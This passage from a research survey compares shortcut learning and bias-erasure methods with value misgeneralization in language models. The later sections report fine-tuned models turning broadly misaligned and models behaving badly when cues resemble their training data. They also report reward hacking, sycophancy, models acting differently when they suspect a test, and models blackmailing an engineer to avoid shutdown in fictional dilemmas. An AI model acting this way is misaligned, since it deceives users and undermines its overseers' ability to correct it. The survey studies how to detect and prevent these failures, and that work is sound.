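In the example, the first classifier uses only *a*, so the first round removes *a* and leaves *c*. A new classifier can still predict the attribute from *c* with 74% accuracy, because *c* and the attribute are both correlated with the label. The second round therefore removes *c* too, which leaves nothing to predict the label from.

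*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated training with a formula. It proves that no linear classifier predicting the group can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average representation. This is because a linear classifier's average score for a group depends only on that group's average representation. Among the linear edits that make these averages equal, the formula gives the one that changes the representations least.

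In the example, *c* averages +0.48 in one group and −0.48 in the other. LEACE removes this difference and leaves a single number, *c* − 0.48*a*, which averages zero in both groups.

| Stage | What is left | Attribute: fitted linear classifier | Attribute: any classifier | Label: fitted linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | *c* and *a* | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| One round of INLP | *c* | 74% | 74% | 80% |
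| Two rounds of INLP | Nothing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| LEACE | *c* − 0.48*a* | 50% | 100% | 80% |

A nonlinear classifier can reach the 100% in the last row because the number that LEACE leaves has a different value for each of the four combinations of cues. The classifier can look up the attribute from that value.

The same thing happens in real representations. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated words from female-associated ones fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. *LEACE* conjectures that blocking every possible classifier without damaging the representation is intractable unless developers know in detail how the data arose.

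LEACE removes fewer dimensions than INLP. To erase information about 18 parts of speech from the language model BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left some of the information readable. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) similarly found that one well-chosen projection kept linear classifiers from recovering the targeted information about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbed the other relationships between words less.

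### Why removal costs something

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this kind of erasure has a drawback whenever the attribute and the label are associated. Let π₁ and π₀ be the shares of positive examples in the two attribute groups, and take any linear score computed from the erased representation.

1. Suppose that the score reveals nothing about the attribute beyond what the label already reveals. Negative examples then have the same average score *m* in both groups, and positive examples have the same average *m* + *d*.
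2. The average scores of the two groups are *m* + π₁*d* and *m* + π₀*d*.
3. Erasure makes these equal, so (π₁ − π₀)*d* = 0.
4. If the attribute and the label are associated, π₁ and π₀ differ, so *d* must be zero. The score then doesn't separate positive examples from negative ones on average.

A useful linear score must therefore reveal the attribute among examples with the same label. In the worked example, after LEACE, positive examples average 0.12 in one group and 1.08 in the other. The earlier proof that a fair representation cannot be both effective and harmless covers all kinds of information. This proof covers only linear scores, but it leads to an estimate of the size of the trade-off.

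He and colleagues propose a variant, TC-LEACE, that equalises the group averages separately for each label. In the worked example, it leaves exactly the core cue. This does not hide the attribute completely, since the core cue still reveals it 74% of the time.

The two methods correspond to different fairness criteria. *LEACE* proves that its condition amounts to demographic parity for linear classifiers, and He and colleagues describe theirs as a counterpart of equalised odds. Developers therefore have to decide which criterion suits the task before they erase an attribute, whether it is a background or a gender.

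He et al. tested both methods on 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a pneumothorax, and the attribute was the presence of a chest drain, which they treated as private information about past treatment. The figures are AUCs for one network pretrained on X-rays.

| What a new classifier tries to detect | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
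| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Drain, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE made the linear pneumothorax classifier much worse and still left drains fairly easy to detect. It also overcorrected. Before LEACE, a pneumothorax was easier to detect with a drain than without one, and afterward it was harder. The neural network got only a little worse, because LEACE constrains only linear classifiers.

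The researchers then tested 85 pairs of CelebA attributes with four image networks. The linear classifier's loss from erasure was largest for strongly associated pairs, and a formula based on the original representations predicted most of the loss closely. The formula uses how strongly the two attributes are associated and how well the classifier separates the labels within each group, but not what the attributes mean. This is good evidence that the loss from erasure doesn't depend on whether an attribute is social.

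### Erasure applied to race and gender

Ravfogel and colleagues varied the association between dialect and sentiment in tweets, again using dialect as a proxy for race. They changed only the share of positive tweets in African American English and kept the overall numbers equal. The gap is the difference in true positive rates.

| Share of positive tweets in African American English | Accuracy: before / after INLP | Gap: before / after INLP |
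|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% / 75% | 0.19 / 0.16 |
| 60% | 78% / 74% | 0.29 / 0.22 |
| 70% | 81% / 66% | 0.38 / 0.24 |
| 80% | 84% / 67% | 0.45 / 0.15 |

Part of the drop in the last row is intended, because INLP was meant to stop the model from using dialect as a shortcut. But a model that had only stopped using dialect should have scored about 76%, the accuracy when dialect and sentiment were unrelated. The drop to 67% suggests that INLP also removed useful information about sentiment.

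*LEACE* reports a smaller drop in accuracy, from 79.3% to 77.3%, on the biographies dataset, where models predict occupations. The typical gap between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers refitted the occupation classifier on the erased representations, accuracy recovered to 78.1% and the gap rose to 0.158. This fits the proof by He and colleagues, because the averages for men and women were equal overall but gender could still be readable within an occupation.

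Ravfogel and colleagues had anticipated this problem, so in each round they trained the gender classifier on a single occupation chosen at random. After 300 rounds of INLP, the gap narrowed from 0.184 to 0.095 in their final classifier, which they also trained after erasure. However, accuracy fell further, from 80.9% to 75.2%.

### Scrubbing and balancing the data

Developers can instead delete the attribute from the training data, which researchers call scrubbing. For biographies, this means removing names and pronouns. Ravfogel and colleagues cite earlier research in which a scrubbed classifier's gaps still correlated at 0.71 with the share of women in each occupation. They left the names and pronouns in and used INLP, which reduced the correlation from 0.896 to 0.425 on a similar representation.

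Scrubbing misses clues that people don't think to remove. After removal of ten hand-picked gender directions from word vectors (such as the difference between "he" and "she"), a linear classifier could still identify gender associations with 80.7% accuracy. Removing ten learned directions instead lowered its accuracy to 54.4%. Social attributes may be harder to scrub than harmless ones because signs of gender or ethnicity can be spread across a whole text, whereas a photograph's background usually occupies its own part of the image and can be replaced.

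Balancing keeps the attribute but adds or removes examples until the attribute no longer predicts the label. One dataset of questions about images pairs each question with two images that lead to different answers, so a model can't rely on the question alone. Another approach is to train a model and discard the examples whose labels it predicts easily.

Schwartz and Stanovsky point out that balancing every combination leaves a model nothing to learn. An example is a task with two inputs, each 0 or 1, where the label is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Each input is already balanced on its own, since 0 and 1 appear equally often with both labels, but the pairs are not, because each pair determines the label. To balance the pairs, a developer would have to add a copy of every pair with the opposite label, and no model could then learn the rule. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether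 any amount of balancing can remove all the spurious correlations and still leave enough to learn from.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also describe an arms race between dataset filtering and larger models. HellaSWAG's developers filtered easy examples out of this test of common sense, and the first models scored 47%. Larger models later reached 93%. Schwartz and Stanovsky attribute this partly to larger models finding subtler correlations, although some of the gain could be real improvement.

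The argument is strongest against the goal of removing every spurious correlation. Most developers want to remove a few they can name, and reweighting in the worked example removed one without affecting the core cue. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can remove some correlations and improve generalisation.

### When fixing one shortcut strengthens another

Removing one named correlation can still have side effects if the data contain others. Suppose a bird classifier has three cues that are independent once the label is known: the bird (right 80% of the time), the background (90%) and a watermark (85%). The best predictor gives them weights of ln 4 (about 1.39), ln 9 (about 2.20) and ln 5.7 (about 1.73), respectively. Any two of these weights add up to more than the third, so the predictor chooses the label that at least two cues indicate.

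Now the developers balance the background, and its weight falls to zero. The watermark outweighs the bird, so the predictor always follows the watermark.

| | All three cues | Background balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on data like the original training data | 94% | 85% |
| Accuracy where the watermark is misleading | 72% | 0% |

The developers have removed one shortcut and made the model completely dependent on another. If they had balanced both shortcuts, the model could have relied only on the bird itself. The arithmetic would be the same if the shortcuts were gender and race.

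*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) describes this as the Whac-a-Mole effect, which Li and others documented in 2023. The paper adds that the field lacks a theory of when the effect occurs, and that any set of edits covers only some of the shortcuts in real data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that evaluations usually confirm that a model avoids known shortcuts but don't check whether it now relies on unknown ones.

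### Spillover between social biases

Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, looked for a similar effect among social biases. They used StereoSet, a benchmark in which a model is given a sentence such as "My neighbor is Hispanic" and assigns probabilities to three continuations: a stereotype ("He doesn't speak English"), an anti-stereotype ("He went to college and is a teacher") and an unrelated sentence about dogs.

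The stereotype score is the percentage of examples where the model prefers the stereotype to the anti-stereotype, and the ideal is 50. The coherence score is the percentage where it prefers at least one of these to the unrelated sentence. The main measure combines them:

coherence × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) / 50

They tried four methods on ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters:

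- **Logit steering** finds a direction for a bias from contrasting phrases such as "He is" and "She is", and projects it out of the second-to-last layer.
- **Activation patching** does the same in the last five layers.
- **BiasEdit** changes some of the model's weights so that stereotypes and anti-stereotypes become equally likely.
- **Prompt debiasing** adds an instruction to avoid the bias.

In each of 160 experiments, a method targeted one bias (gender, profession, religion or race), and the researchers measured all four. The combined score for the targeted bias improved significantly in 20.6% of experiments, but the combined score for other biases worsened significantly in 31.5% of checks. Targeting race, for example, lowered the average score for race by 1.70 points and for profession by 3.20.

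These results don't show that models usually trade one bias for another, because the combined score can fall even when bias decreases. For example, if a method lowers the stereotype score from 60 to 55 (50 is unbiased) and coherence from 95 to 80, the bias halves but the combined score drops from 76 to 72.

The fixes also often failed to reduce the bias they targeted. BiasEdit reduced the targeted stereotype score in 72.5% of experiments, prompting in 45.0%, activation patching in 42.5% and logit steering in 35%. Some of the harm is therefore better described as damage to the model than as a side effect of a successful fix. Real spillover also occurs, since a plot of the stereotype scores alone shows many cases where the targeted bias fell and others rose. Religion seemed especially prone to spillover, but the benchmark has only 78 religion examples, so one changed answer moves that score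 by 1.3 points.

In *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the opposite pattern, concluding that debiasing partly carries over to related biases. Their method, HEIMAT, uses prompts to find a model's associations with demographic groups, then fine-tunes the model to give the same predictions for prompts that differ only in the group mentioned. They applied it to gender and race and checked seven other biases on CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark of paired sentences where the ideal score is again 50.

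Their own table shows more mixed results. Of the 35 scores for untargeted biases, 26 moved closer to 50 and 9 further away. BERT's score for religion improved from 71.39 to 43.81, but its score for age worsened from 55.23 to 63.22. A French model's score for nationality, which is among the 26, went from 62.45 to 37.94, so a preference for stereotypes became an almost equal preference for anti-stereotypes.

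| | Chand and colleagues | Lan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Biases targeted | One at a time | Gender and race |
| Methods | Projection, weight editing, prompts | Fine-tuning on matched prompts |
| Models in the spillover test | Ten language models, 1 to 7 billion parameters | Five smaller models, three English and two French |
| Measure | Stereotype preference combined with coherence | Stereotype preference only |
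| Effect on other biases | 31.5% of checks significantly worse | 26 of 35 scores closer to 50, 9 further away |

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Both found that a fix for one bias can change others, and a similar share of scores got worse in each, although only Chand and colleagues counted significant changes. The methods probably explain much of the difference in tone. HEIMAT barely changed BERT's average score on a set of language tasks (79.24 before, 79.09 after), whereas coherence fell in seven of Chand and colleagues' ten models.

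The carry-over may also be less specific than it seems, because the fine-tuning may have made the models less sensitive to demographic words in general. Only 7 of the 10 scores for gender and race moved closer to 50, about the same proportion as for the biases that HEIMAT did not target. A better test would run HEIMAT and the other four methods on the same models and report stereotype preference and coherence separately.

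### Benevolence bias

Training that steers a model towards acceptable behaviour can also shift answers that nobody meant to change. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked language models to answer survey questions as particular people would. The models tended to give kinder, safer and more socially approved answers than real respondents did.

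For a question with *N* options ordered from least to most benevolent, the researchers gave option *i* a value of *i*/*N* and subtracted the human average from the model's. The mean difference was 0.066 for aversion to harm, 0.059 for social desirability and only 0.001 for softening of emotions. On a question with four options, 0.066 equals about a quarter of respondents moving up one option. The paper describes 18 models but lists 23 in its results, so its exact counts are uncertain.

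Training after pretraining is the likely source of the bias. In one family of models, instruction tuning increased the bias at four of the five sizes tested. The researchers also told three models to play antisocial and self-interested people. In these roles, the models' answers on social desirability, helping others and aversion to harm were never less benevolent than the average human respondent's.

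Li and colleagues corrected the shift without retraining. They asked each question twice, once with a description of the person and once with a neutral prompt, and divided the first set of probabilities by a power of the second:

corrected P(answer) ∝ P(answer | person) / P(answer | neutral)^α

Suppose a model gives the benevolent answer a probability of 70% for a certain person and 80% under the neutral prompt. The corrected probability is 54% with α = 0.5 and 37% with α = 1. In one tested model, all six kinds of benevolence bias were close to zero when α was about 0.5, but several overshot the human baseline when α was 1. Developers therefore need human answers to decide how large α should be.

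Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training overcorrected for discrimination in hiring and lending. Benevolence bias makes this more plausible, because it shows that such training can push a model's answers past the human average. But the support is weak, because benevolence bias is not a bias for or against a social group.

### When a model should notice group membership

A bird classifier that ignores every background may lose some accuracy without wronging anyone. But ignoring group membership can be a mistake in itself, such as ignoring age when estimating someone's risk of Alzheimer's disease. Similarly, a model that suggests food for a religious festival should take the religion into account. Researchers sometimes call the ability to recognise such cases "difference awareness".

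HEIMAT cannot separate harmful biases from harmless common knowledge, because its training objective penalises any difference between groups. Lan and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that Christians are more likely than followers of other religions to be found in churches. A model that gave every religion the same probability in that setting would score better on the training objective but represent the world less accurately. They leave the problem to future work.

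Benchmarks can reward the same mistake. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs treat 50 as the ideal score for every bias, so a model that ignored groups entirely could do very well on both. Chand and colleagues note criticism that some StereoSet items reflect innocuous associations or ambiguous contexts.

A better test would mix questions where a person's group should make no difference with questions where it should, and report the two scores separately. Someone would still have to sort the questions. Many are easy to sort, since the name on a résumé should make no difference and a patient's age should matter in a diagnosis, but people disagree about others, such as the gender of nurses in generated images.

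## What the comparison implies for values a model learns by accident

If the answers in a model's training data share a political slant or a malicious tone, the model may bring that slant or tone into conversations on other subjects. This is an example of value-relevant misgeneralization, in which a model carries an unintended value, preference or persona from its training data into new situations. A persona is the character the model answers as, such as a careful teacher or a reckless adviser. The surface cues in reward-model data can also introduce an unwanted preference.

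The terms from shortcut research can describe this in two ways, depending on whether the spurious attribute is a persona or a topic.

| Role | Waterbirds | A persona spreads | A topic triggers bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature | The bird | The task, such as writing code | What the user asks for |
| Spurious attribute | The background | The character behind the answers | The situation the user describes |
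| Label | Kind of bird | The answer in the training data | A good or a harmful answer |
| Rare or missing group | Waterbirds on land | The same task, done by a well-meaning author | The same situation, with a good answer |

The last column is close to the bird example because both the topic and the background are in the input. A persona is harder to handle. It is a property of the answers, and the model has to infer it, so a developer cannot swap it for another in the input.

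### The insecure-code case

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025, and *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes and reuses the original datasets. In the main dataset, an assistant writes Python code with security flaws that the user did not ask for, and gives no warning. Models fine-tuned on these examples praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance.

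Two control datasets help to locate the cause. One pairs the same requests with secure code. The other has the same insecure code, but the user asks for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither control produced broad misalignment on the standard questions. Because the second control used the same insecure code, learning to write that code cannot be enough on its own to cause the misalignment. The second control changed the intent that the answer implied, since an assistant that hides a flaw from a user is deceiving them, while one that gives a teacher a flawed example is helping. The implied intent, rather than the task, seems to be the correlated factor that generalized.

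Later results complicate this. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the educational data and found almost no misalignment on standard questions, but 7.1% when they gave the questions a similar classroom framing. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without that framing. GPT-4o barely showed the effect (0.3%). Nadaf found that the educational data had no advantage on a smaller model with 14 billion parameters. After training on it, 4.5% to 8.0% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% after training on the ordinary insecure code. The first training step did push that model further towards misaligned answers on the ordinary version than on the educational one, but the difference was only about 7% of the push the two versions had in common.

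The training answers don't have to be harmful either. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, produced some emergent misalignment by training a model to express odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They suggest that the model perceives malign intent even in these answers. It could also be learning something broader, such as being a character who differs from the usual assistant. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to reverse misalignment almost at once, but that differences in response length explained most of the reversal. Implied intent still best explains the original controls, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the model, the data and the questions.

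### The causal account behind GRASP

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, treat emergent misalignment as shortcut learning. In their causal diagram, the curation process *C* is a common cause of the task *T* that the examples teach and the persona *S* that they share. Both *T* and *S* shape the fine-tuned model, which produces the answers.

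For insecure code, *C* was an instruction to GPT-4o to write code with subtle, hidden vulnerabilities, as a malicious actor would. Every example therefore contains both the task and the persona. In the educational version, the curators kept the task, *T*, and changed the persona, *S*.

To explain how a persona could affect other subjects, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues write the model's answers as a mixture over personas *p*:

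P(*y* | *x*) = Σ_p P(*y* | *x*, *p*) · P(*p* | *x*)

Suppose a malicious persona has a weight of 0.1% on an ordinary question and gives a harmful answer half the time. The model then gives a harmful answer 0.05% of the time. If fine-tuning raises the weight to 8%, the rate becomes 4%, although the model has learned nothing new about the question.

The equation does not explain why the weight should rise on ordinary questions. A model could fit the training data just as well by adopting the persona only when someone asks for code. One possible reason is that training favours the easier solution, as with other shortcuts. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises research in which different misaligned models converged on a shared internal representation. The researchers argued that the broad solution is more stable than the narrow one and achieves a lower loss.

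### How GRASP finds and blocks a persona

GRASP (gradient projection of associated spurious patterns) fine-tunes the model twice, first to identify the persona and then to learn the task without it. Neither run requires persona labels.

Both runs use LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weight matrices alone and adds a small correction Δ*W* to each. The correction is roughly the sum of the gradients from the *N* training examples, and the method assumes that each gradient splits into a persona part and a task part. It then makes three further assumptions:

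1. **The persona is coherent.** Its part of the gradient points in the same direction in every example and varies only in size, with an average size of *a*.
2. **The task is complex.** Its average gradient has size *m* and spreads about evenly over *r* directions. Insecure code, for instance, includes database attacks, buffer overflows and passwords written into the program.
3. **The persona is surprising.** The pretrained model does not expect this persona to go with this task, so the persona's gradient is much larger than the task's (*a* is much larger than *m*).

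Under these assumptions, the persona adds *Na* to the correction along one direction, while the task adds at most *Nm*/√*r* along any direction. The persona should therefore dominate. A standard decomposition (the singular value decomposition) splits Δ*W* into simple patterns in order of strength, each of which reads one direction *v* from the layer's input and writes one direction *u* to its output. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that the strongest pattern matches the persona with an overlap of at least

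1 − 2*m*/(*a*√*r*) − (a term that shrinks as 1/√*N*)

where 1 is a perfect match. If the persona's gradient is five times the task's and the task spreads over 16 directions, the overlap is at least 0.9 with enough data. If the two gradients are equally large and the task has only one direction, the bound is −1, which guarantees nothing. More data would not help in that case, because the middle term doesn't depend on *N*.

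Like Just Train Twice, GRASP works only if the first run picks up the shortcut, which here means the persona has to be the strongest pattern. If the task is simple or the persona is unsurprising, the task itself could be the strongest pattern.

For the second run, the developer discards the first correction, keeps the directions *u* and *v* for each layer, and starts again from the pretrained model. At every step, the algorithm removes the part of the gradient *g* that lies along the persona's pattern:

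*g* ← *g* − ⟨*g*, *uv*ᵀ⟩ *uv*ᵀ

Here ⟨*g*, *uv*ᵀ⟩ measures how much of the gradient lies along the pattern. The rest of the gradient goes through unchanged.

This removes the correlation but keeps the concept. Suppose the pretrained model connects *v* to *u* with a strength of 0.3, and ordinary fine-tuning would raise this to 2. GRASP keeps it at about 0.3, whereas erasing the concept would in effect set it to zero. The difference matters because a model can make good use of a concept that it should not adopt as part of its own character. For example, representing what a scammer intends helps a model recognise a scam.

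### GRASP's results

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested the method on insecure code, bad medical advice, and financial Reddit posts, 70% of them right-leaning and 30% neutral. They scored political lean from 0 (left) to 1 (right) on subjects such as healthcare and immigration. The misalignment rates in the table leave out incoherent answers.

| | Insecure code | Bad medical advice | Right-leaning financial posts |
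|---|---|---|---|
| Model size (parameters) | 32 billion | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Training examples | 6,000 | 7,049 | 3,407 |
| Unwanted effect, ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% misaligned | 2.7% misaligned | Lean of 0.473 |
| Unwanted effect, GRASP | 0.0% misaligned | 0.5% misaligned | Lean of 0.397 |
| Task score, ordinary fine-tuning | 93.9% | 2.28 out of 5 | 0.77 out of 5 |
| Task score, GRASP | 92.3% | 2.28 out of 5 | 0.99 out of 5 |

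On insecure code, GRASP left no misaligned answers among 800 and kept 98% of the task score. The task is to write vulnerable code, so a high score means the model still learned the task. GRASP needed three passes through the data to reach that score, compared with about two for ordinary fine-tuning, and scored 86.2% after two. A rival version that identified the persona from labelled examples had 0.6% misalignment after one pass but 3.3% after two, because the model encoded the persona in other directions. Misalignment did not rise again in this way with GRASP.

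The fivefold reduction on medical advice starts from a low rate, about 20 misaligned answers in 800, and ends at about 4. Removing the persona's direction only when the model answers, without retraining, reduced misalignment further, to 0.3%. But that model refused 65 of the 800 questions, and its task score fell to 1.18.

In the political test, the model had a lean of 0.336 before fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning moved it 0.137 to the right, and GRASP moved it 0.061, less than half as far. The model trained with GRASP also gave better financial advice than the one trained ordinarily, but the original model scored 1.69 on financial content, well above both. Fine-tuning therefore made the model worse at the task it was meant to improve, so this test shows that GRASP can limit drift but is a poor example of preserving a useful skill.

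Nadaf's results partly support the principle but give reason for caution about the method. Deleting a persona's directions from a model's activations throughout fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero, but the model also stopped giving the narrow bad advice it was being trained to give. This fits the view that deletion removes too much, although both scores come from the same alignment rating and so are not independent. Blocking the same directions in the weight gradient, which is closer to GRASP, had no real effect (26.6% compared with 26.7%). The results may differ from GRASP's because Nadaf found the directions by contrasting reckless and careful personas in the untouched model, not by decomposing a first fine-tune. A third test, which blocked weight directions shared by several misaligned models, lowered misalignment only from 22.6% to 20.9%, so the way the developer finds the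 direction seems to matter a great deal.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts to ask openly for the unwanted behaviour. After training, the developer uses the model with ordinary prompts. Two groups developed the method at about the same time and published it under the same main title.

Inoculation might work because each example pushes the weights in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives the response. If the model gives an unwanted response a probability of 10%, the push towards it is proportional to 0.9. If an instruction to misbehave raises the probability to 90%, the push falls to 0.1, a ninth as much. Tan and colleagues similarly propose that training on an expected trait puts less pressure on the model to change in general. They also think the educational framing of insecure code works as a form of inoculation.

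*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on a harmless shortcut and three kinds of unwanted behaviour, which makes it the most direct test here of whether one fix works on both. The baseline was a model trained on unchanged data and given a safety instruction at test time. The last column shows how well the strength with which a prompt elicited the behaviour before training predicted its success as an inoculation.

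| Unwanted behaviour | Model | Training data | Result | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment shortcut | Llama 3 8B | Restaurant reviews that mention ambiance are always positive | The best prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy, and the worst still clearly beat the baseline | 0.90 |
| Reward hacking | Qwen 2 7B | Code that passes only the test it can see | All four prompts beat the baseline | 0.57 (on Mixtral) |
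| Sycophancy | Gemma 2B | Maths help for users who are always right | Most prompts that said the user was correct worked, but prompts about praise mostly failed | 0.57 |
| Toxicity | Qwen 2 7B | Persuasive but toxic replies from Reddit | Four of five prompts beat the baseline | 0.69 |

The results do not split clearly by whether the behaviour is harmless or harmful. Every prompt helped against reward hacking, as with the sentiment shortcut. With two of the four prompts, the model wrote more correct solutions after training than before, although every training example was a hack. The four settings use different models and measures, so the sizes of the gains are not comparable.

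The settings differ more clearly in how easily a developer can name the problem. The sentiment prompt could state exactly that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment. Sycophancy is harder to specify because the training answers both praised the user and agreed with them, and prompts that asked for praise reduced the praise but had little effect on the agreement. Wording also mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

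Wichers and colleagues acknowledge that developers have to know the unwanted behaviour before they can ask for it. This limitation is more serious for values than for a sentiment dataset with a planted shortcut, because nobody expected training on insecure code to make a model praise Nazis. Tan and colleagues partly avoid the problem with a general instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which greatly reduced misalignment from training on insecure code, reward hacking and odd tastes. Inoculation can also affect traits it does not target, much as fixes for one social bias can change others. When Tan and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against answering in Spanish, it also learned less of the habit of answering in capital letters.

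### Misalignment that depends on a cue

A model can pass the usual tests after one of these fixes and still behave badly when a prompt resembles its training data. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. In their simplest example, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions. When they changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to mention a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

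Mixing harmful data with good data had the same effect on a larger scale. When GPT-4o was trained on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations, its misalignment stayed below 0.4% on standard questions but rose to 22.3% when an instruction told it to format its answer as a Python string. As often happens with spurious correlations, good average behavior hid bad behavior on one group of prompts.

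Training on good data afterwards worked better. After 10,000 helpful conversations, the misalignment rate had fallen to 0.41% with the Python instruction, still about ten times the rate without it.

Inoculation can itself create a cue that triggers the unwanted behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a dataset with 90 answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, on harmless subjects such as a favourite composer. Without inoculation, 31% of the model's replies gave its name as Hitler. When they trained models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most almost never claimed the name without an instruction, but did so nearly every time when the instruction returned. An instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in many runs, so the models were responding partly to the words rather than their meaning. *Inoculation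 Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found similar cues in a later variant of the method, where every test prompt that resembled the training instruction increased misalignment.

### "Teaching Claude Why"

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic ran into a related problem when they trained a model on cases that resembled a test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes fictional dilemmas where an AI system can reach its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in an average of 22% of cases across three such tests.

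They first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then generated better answers, in which the assistant explained its ethical reasoning, and training on these lowered the rate to about 3%. A larger set of such answers (85 million tokens, or pieces of text) lowered it to about 1%.

A very different dataset did as well with 3 million tokens. Its users face the ethical dilemma and ask for advice, so the assistant never has to resist temptation itself. The quality of the advice mattered more than the situation. When the researchers didn't have Claude revise each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave), the rate was 19%.

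Training on cases like the test improved the test score without reducing misalignment on separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did better on those audits. Kutasov and colleagues also report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included dilemmas like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. They conclude that training on test-like cases is risky because it removes little misalignment and makes the rest harder to detect.

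One possible explanation is that the model learned the easiest rule that fitted the examples, as the networks did in the equal-cues experiment. A transcript in which an assistant declines to blackmail someone fits several rules, such as "respect people's privacy" and "do nothing drastic when an email mentions a shutdown". The second is narrower and may be easier to learn. Adding the reasons for declining eliminates some of these rules. Kutasov and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

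### Where the analogy fails

Shortcut research depends on labelled cases where the cue and the label disagree, such as images of waterbirds on land. But nobody can list every situation in which an assistant might reveal a bad value, as Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge about their own training.

Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about ordinary behaviour in *Chunky Post-Training*, finding that models released in 2025 often applied a behaviour in the wrong place because of incidental features of a prompt. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect and the right answer was 13. Claude Opus 4.5 treated a parent's message about accidentally locking a child in a room as a riddle. Murray and colleagues argue that this differs from classical shortcut learning, where the true feature is usually well defined. Training data for an assistant show that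 it should sometimes correct people or solve riddles, but seldom specify when it shouldn't.

Even with a complete list of situations, people would disagree about some of the answers, whereas nobody disputes whether a duck is a waterbird. GRASP's political test used the untouched model's score of 0.336, left of the scale's midpoint, as its target. Someone who thinks an assistant should be neutral could regard part of the drift as an improvement. The measure can also be wrong in the same way as biased labels. Kutasov and colleagues got worse results when they selected training transcripts with the preference model Anthropic used to score answers than when they used a simple check for bad behaviour. They think the preference model was poor at judging good conduct in these dilemmas.

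Testing raises a further problem because a language model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test. An image classifier might also respond to quirks of a test set, but it has no concept of a test. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the dilemmas, so the pretraining data could not have included them. A model could still identify an artificial situation as a test. Dubiński and colleagues did not study this, but if mentioning a fishing trip can change a model's behaviour, signs of a test plausibly could too. Good behaviour on the test would then be weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere.

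### Lessons that survive

The most useful lesson from shortcut research is to add the missing group to the training data. Mai and Kaczér (2026), in *ContextLift*, treat conditional misalignment as a spurious correlation and apply this fix. They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on 5,400 examples of bad security, legal or medical advice. A common defence is to mix in ordinary requests with good answers, and here there were 1,080 of them. But those requests never mention the user's legal or medical situation, so the training data still has no examples that pair such a situation with a good answer.

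The method takes sentences from the fine-tuning data in which users describe their situation and attaches them to copies of the ordinary requests, leaving the good answers unchanged. The copies replace half of the added examples, so the total stays the same. The table shows how often the model gave misaligned answers to general questions that followed a sentence about the user's situation in the relevant field.

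| Examples added to the bad advice | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| Ordinary requests with good answers | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Half of them, plus exact copies | 22.1% | 39.8% | 59.1% |
| Half of them, plus copies with an everyday situation | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| Half of them, plus copies with a situation from the bad advice data | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

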